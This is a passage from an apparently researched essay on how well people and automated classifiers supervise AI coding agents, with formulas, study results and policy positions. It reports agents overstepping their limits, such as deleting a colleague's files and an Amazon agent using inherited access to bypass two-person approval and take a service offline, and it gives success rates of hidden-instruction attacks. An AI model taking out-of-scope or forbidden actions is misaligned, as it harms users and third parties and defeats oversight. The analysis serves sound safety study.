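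A different kind of check can do much better. Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment with no network access and records what changes. A model then reviews those changes, and if it blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm occurred in 6.9% of tasks, down from 62.7%. Caper blocked the command in only 2.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. But it can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, so it is less useful for an agent whose job is to send messages or make payments.

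Vague requests cause a different problem. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs", and didn't always specify whose jobs or which ones. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that affected something outside the permitted scope. In 51 of these, the classifier never reviewed the action because the agent was editing a file inside the project folder. Ji and colleagues stress that they made the test difficult on purpose and that its result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

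In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same requests to newer versions of three coding agents. The table shows how many out-of-scope actions each agent's check approved, first during the original tasks and then when the researchers retested the same actions after adding a sentence stating what the agent could change.

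| Agent | Approved, original request | Approved, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% |

Using a stronger model as the check did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it reduced misses only because the stronger model often refused to answer, and the program treats a refusal as a block.

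The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A second model can't correct the agent's guess if it lacks the same fact. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The agent chose a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

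The user does know that fact, which gives a person at the prompt an advantage over any classifier. But that knowledge may help more if the user states it before the work starts. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the answer key, and real users would probably forget some of the limits that matter.

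### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature. By default, Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits in place of the user. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewing agent can read the output of earlier commands. Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews.

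*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 need review, and the reviewing agent approves 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way in four cases and asks the user in the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped 720 times.

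Unlike Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's don't include a comparison with people. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, which is close to the 89% for auto mode, but the two companies used different tests. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, which shows that it seldom blocks requests that users would approve. This is weak evidence of safety, since users may have approved some of those requests without reading them.

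A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is a better measure of what Auto-review adds, because it compared the same OpenAI model with and without the feature. Hidden instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access to the computer and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's own models without auto mode, which left almost no room to measure what auto mode's classifier adds. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

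### Trust in the check

An automated check could recreate the trap if people come to rely on the check as they once relied on the agent. Anthropic staff seem very confident in theirs. When Willison asked them how they use Claude Code safely, they replied that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. One of them, Cat Wu, said that for the main risks they worry about, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer".

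Users' own experience probably adds to that confidence. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, so people regularly see the classifier at work, but they may see nothing when it misses something. Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when they knew their tool was more accurate, and developers who have read about the 89% may do the same when they review finished work.

More trust doesn't necessarily mean more harm, however. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode would let through as many dangerous commands as manual approval only if the agent attempted about eight times as many. The margin would be much smaller for vague requests, where Claude Code's classifier missed about half of the out-of-scope actions.

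People still have to decide what to do when the classifier keeps blocking an agent, and by then they may have gone weeks without reading a permission prompt. This looks like the takeover request in a Level 3 car, but the agent can wait, and the prompt comes with a warning that something may be wrong. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three wrong blocks in a row would happen by chance only about once in 16 million sequences, so repeated blocks usually have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the classifier is usually missing information about the user's systems, in which case approving is right. But people may learn to approve every time, including when an agent is repeatedly trying to do something harmful.

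People who review only the actions a classifier blocks should have an easier job than people who read every prompt. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 83% of those while wrongly blocking 0.4% of the rest. Among 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. About one in six blocked actions would then be dangerous, which is much closer to the share in Yan's experiment, where people stopped 60% of unwanted actions. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge actions that a classifier has already blocked.

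Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. A user can follow this advice without leaving auto mode by adding a rule that requires a prompt before certain commands. But Claude Code sends commands that match such a rule straight to the user, and the classifier doesn't review them. The user's review therefore replaces the classifier's, and makes those commands safer only if the user is more reliable than the classifier. An engineer who reads a few important commands a week may be, but Anthropic's testers were far less reliable.

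## When is a supervised agent more dangerous than no agent or an unsupervised one?

Work can be done by hand, by a supervised agent, or by an agent running alone. The supervised agent is probably not the most harmful of the three when the agent and the work stay the same. It can be when people rely on a supervisor instead of better protection, or hand over much more work because someone is watching. No published study seems to have measured harm under all three arrangements, so arguments on either side rely on arithmetic and on experiments that measured something else.

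### A fuller formula for harm

The earlier formula gave the expected harm of one task. Comparing whole ways of working also requires the number of actions and the share of errors that people manage to repair:

expected harm = n × e × (1 − c) × (1 − u) × h

As before, e is the serious-error rate (now per action), c is the catch rate and h is the average harm, now counted only for missed errors that nobody repairs in time. There are two new terms:

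- n is the number of actions over some period, such as a month.
- u is the share of missed errors that someone repairs in time, before they do lasting harm.

"In time" matters. PocketOS got its database back, but too late to spare its customers, so that error wouldn't count.

Errors may come in runs, although the formula treats them as separate events. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied 163 recorded coding-agent sessions and found that earlier errors in a session helped predict later ones. A supervisor who stops the first error may therefore prevent several more, which a simple catch rate would not count. The evidence is thin, since the sessions used to test the predictions contained only 52 errors.

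### What happens when the system improves

Two illustrative examples show why an improvement can be dangerous in a car but much less so in an agent. In both, the new version makes a tenth as many serious errors per mile or per action, and its supervisor pays less attention. The share of missed errors that people repair and the harm from each unrepaired error stay the same.

| | Serious errors | Catch rate | Missed errors |
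|---|---|---|---|
| Car, old version | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Car, new version | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Agent, old version | 1,000 | 17% | 830 |
| Agent, new version | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| Agent, new version, 20 times as many actions | 2,000 | 5% | 1,900 |

The better car does twice as much harm as the old one, which is the trap as people usually describe it, but the better agent's harm per action falls almost ninefold. The agent's supervisor got worse at catching errors too, but was already missing 83% of them, so that share couldn't rise much.

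But people may give a better agent more to do. If it takes 20 times as many actions, 1,900 errors get through, or 2.3 times as many as before. If nobody repaired any of the old agent's missed errors, people would have to repair about 56% of the new agent's in time to bring the harm back to its old level. Repairing the same share of both agents' missed errors would lower both totals but leave the ratio at 2.3.

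The car's catch rates are invented. The agent's catch rates are the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. The refusal rate fell over the course of a session, not because the agent improved, so the experiment doesn't show that a better agent would cause the same drop.

If a supervisor catches a share c of errors, losing that supervisor altogether multiplies the number of errors that get through by 1/(1 − c). The factor is 100 for the driver who catches 99% of errors, but only 1.2 for the agent's supervisor, who catches 17%. The car would have to become 100 times more reliable to go without a driver at no extra risk, while the agent's error rate would have to fall by only 17%. When a supervisor already catches few errors, further loss of attention makes little difference, so the number of actions and the share of errors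 people repair matter more.

Even the car example works only because the driver starts out catching such a high share of errors. Volvo's test-track experiment suggested a catch rate closer to 70%. At that rate, 3.3 times as many errors would get through if the driver stopped catching any, and a tenfold improvement in the car would more than offset that.

The twentyfold increase in actions is also only an assumption. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. With 25% more actions, the better agent in the example would let through about 119 errors, far fewer than 830. But pull requests are a poor measure of actions, since an agent may take hundreds of actions to produce one. If people would otherwise have done the extra work by hand, the errors they would have made also belong in the comparison.

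### How a supervisor could make things worse

Suppose the same agent does the same work on the same files, with and without a supervisor. The supervisor's interventions may introduce errors as well as stop them. If a is the number of serious errors they introduce per action, and those errors are as harmful as the agent's own, the supervisor does more harm than good when

a > c × e

If an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 13.6% of those errors, supervision makes the agent more dangerous once harmful interventions exceed about one in 7,400 actions. This threshold falls as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors left to catch.

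Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have been worse than no supervisor, since their overrides left them less accurate than the better tool alone. But a recruiter who overrules correct advice makes a wrong decision, whereas a developer who refuses a harmless command usually just loses time. Some interventions can still do damage, such as stopping an agent halfway through moving a database. A supervisor who only approves or refuses single commands would rarely do that, and so is unlikely to be worse than no supervisor.

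Supervision is more likely to do harm indirectly, by making other protection seem unnecessary. Suppose one team runs an agent unsupervised on a disposable copy of its systems, where people can repair 95% of errors in time. Another team runs the same agent on its real systems, where people can repair only half, and has someone approve each action. If the approver catches 13.6% of serious errors, the share that does lasting harm is

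supervised: (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 43%

unsupervised: 1 − 0.95 = 5%

The supervised agent does more than eight times as much harm per action. Most of the difference comes from working on the real systems, but if the team accepted that risk because someone would be watching, the supervision is part of the cause. A team that approves actions by hand instead of using a better automated check makes a similar mistake.

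Whether a supervised agent is more dangerous than no agent depends mostly on the agent's error rate. If the supervisor catches 13.6% of the agent's errors, fewer errors get through than when a person works by hand only if the agent's error rate is less than about 1.16 times the person's. Coding agents may already be close to that threshold, judging by merged pull requests, where agents and people introduced bugs at similar rates, counting only bugs that somebody later noticed.

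### Do people and AI do worse together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured the quality of the work and not the harm it did. People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by about 0.23.

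| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19, not significant |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with one study that used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. When identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

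This doesn't support the strong claim that the combination is worse than both people alone and AI alone, even if we use quality of work as a proxy for safety. It is still sometimes taken as evidence that human supervision backfires. People who judged hotel reviews with the AI did worse than the AI alone but much better than people without it, which was also the average pattern. The results do suggest that a person adds less, and may lower performance, once the AI is clearly better at the task.

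The experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23, which left open the possibility that newer systems worked better with people.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis by the same three researchers, makes that less likely. Its AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments but remains statistically significant.

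The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That could be a reason to have a person set limits and an agent do the work within them, rather than have both judge the same command. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test. They also checked only small samples of their agents' work.

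*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) looked more directly at the skills that oversight needs, such as checking facts, reading long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly. Combining its answers with those of people recruited online, according to how confident each was, raised that to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached only about 78%.

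Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and the improvement was not statistically significant where the model was wrong. That is a poor sign for supervision, which is useful only when the AI is wrong. A developer who knows the project should do better than a stranger recruited online, but newer models also leave fewer errors to find.

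*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, cites three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that performed better with a person involved than agents did alone. CowPilot, a web agent, asks for help when it gets stuck, according to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. A stuck agent is presumably worse at that step than the person it asks, so this fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations work best where people are better than the AI. The benefit may therefore shrink as agents get stuck less often.

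### The missing comparison

The studies closest to a three-way comparison of people, supervised agents and unsupervised agents measured performance. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organisation, people scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with an assistant. In a second study covering a wider range of tasks, people with the assistant did worse than the best models alone at every level of difficulty. But those tasks relied on files the assistant couldn't open, so the comparison was unfair to the people using it.

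*Tendem* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a commercial service in which agents do the routine steps and human experts check and correct the work. On 94 freelance-style tasks, the combination produced better work than either people or AI alone, with good results on 74.5% of tasks. The service's developers chose the tasks and ran the test themselves. The reviewers were also experts with time to check, unlike a programmer clicking through prompts.

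Neither result shows which arrangement is safest. An agent could finish more tasks than a person and still be more dangerous if its rare failures were worse, such as deleting a customer's records when a person would only have left a form unfinished. The small study of manipulative websites came closer to measuring harm. Its participants usually fell for fewer tricks when supervising an agent, which is evidence against the strong claim, but only for one kind of harm.

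Incident records can't settle the question either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found that every kind occurred at both low and high autonomy. Low-autonomy systems accounted for 453 of the incidents, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the counts because many of those incidents involved ordinary chatbots and nobody knows how much people used each kind of system.

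They did find that failures take a different form when an agent does more by itself. Some of the high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some could not be undone. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, was nominally under close supervision when it was assigned to fix a bug. But it had inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

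Yan and colleagues used a simulation to compare a person in charge, an agent alone and a system that switches between them. Keeping the person in charge gave the best and steadiest work at the highest cost, the agent alone gave the worst and least steady work at the lowest cost, and switching gave the best overall balance. But the model assumes that the person is reliable and sees errors promptly. The partial-automation trap calls both assumptions into question, so the simulation can't test whether the trap occurs.

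A direct experiment would have to be very large because serious errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 2 tasks per 1,000 and supervision halves that. Researchers would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A third group of tasks done by hand would bring the total to about 70,000, and someone would have to check them all for silent errors. Researchers could use far fewer tasks if they planted errors, but that experiment would measure only the catch rate.

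### How much supervision should agents have?

Without that evidence, people disagree about how much freedom to give agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk to people rises with the control they hand over. For instance, a hijacked agent might leak private information that an attacker could use against the user and others. They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, have "a more favorable risk-benefit profile", depending on the task, the degree of autonomy and what the person does.

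They based this view on claims about agents' benefits and harms from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, so they identify ways risk could grow but don't measure it. Their argument is strongest for the last term in the formula, because an agent with more freedom can do more damage with one error. It is weaker for the catch rate, because their scale puts agents that write and run their own code at the top, even though many coding agents do this while a person approves nearly every command. Such an agent is semi-autonomous only if those approvals constrain it.

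Mitchell and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary oversight often fails, but propose repairing it instead of giving it up. Among other measures, reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and not approve work from which they benefit. If such measures raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, 42% fewer errors would get through. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but nobody has shown that these measures can achieve it for agents.

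They also answer the objection that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary, arguing that it relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated and that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. But agents don't have to be perfect for oversight to become unnecessary. If supervisors catch 13.6% of serious errors, an unsupervised agent that makes 13.6% fewer of them lets no more through. If better oversight raised the catch rate to 50%, the agent would have to make half as many. People who want to keep human supervisors therefore have good reason to make them more effective.

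Anthropic puts less weight on approval. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) quotes its view that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The company opposes requiring people to approve every action because it expects such rules to create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted by jc-aiwiki). The rates at which people catch problems at permission prompts support that objection.

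Being in a position to intervene is not much protection by itself, though. It helps with errors that unfold slowly or that people can repair afterwards, but not with a database deleted in one request. Anthropic also suggests that agents can handle more freedom than people give them. This is based partly on the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete, which doesn't show how much damage they do when they fail. Anthropic also sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in people giving them more freedom.

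The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include AI companies, governments and academics, takes a position between these. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Approval requirements can relax as an agent proves reliable. This approach directs attention to the errors that would do the most harm and be hardest to repair.

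The difficult part is showing that an agent is reliable. If someone checks a random sample of n actions and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 actions therefore requires checking about 30,000 actions and finding none. The checks also have to catch errors that cause no visible failure, because otherwise an agent that makes them will appear reliable. Even 30,000 correct file edits would be little evidence that the same agent can safely send payments.
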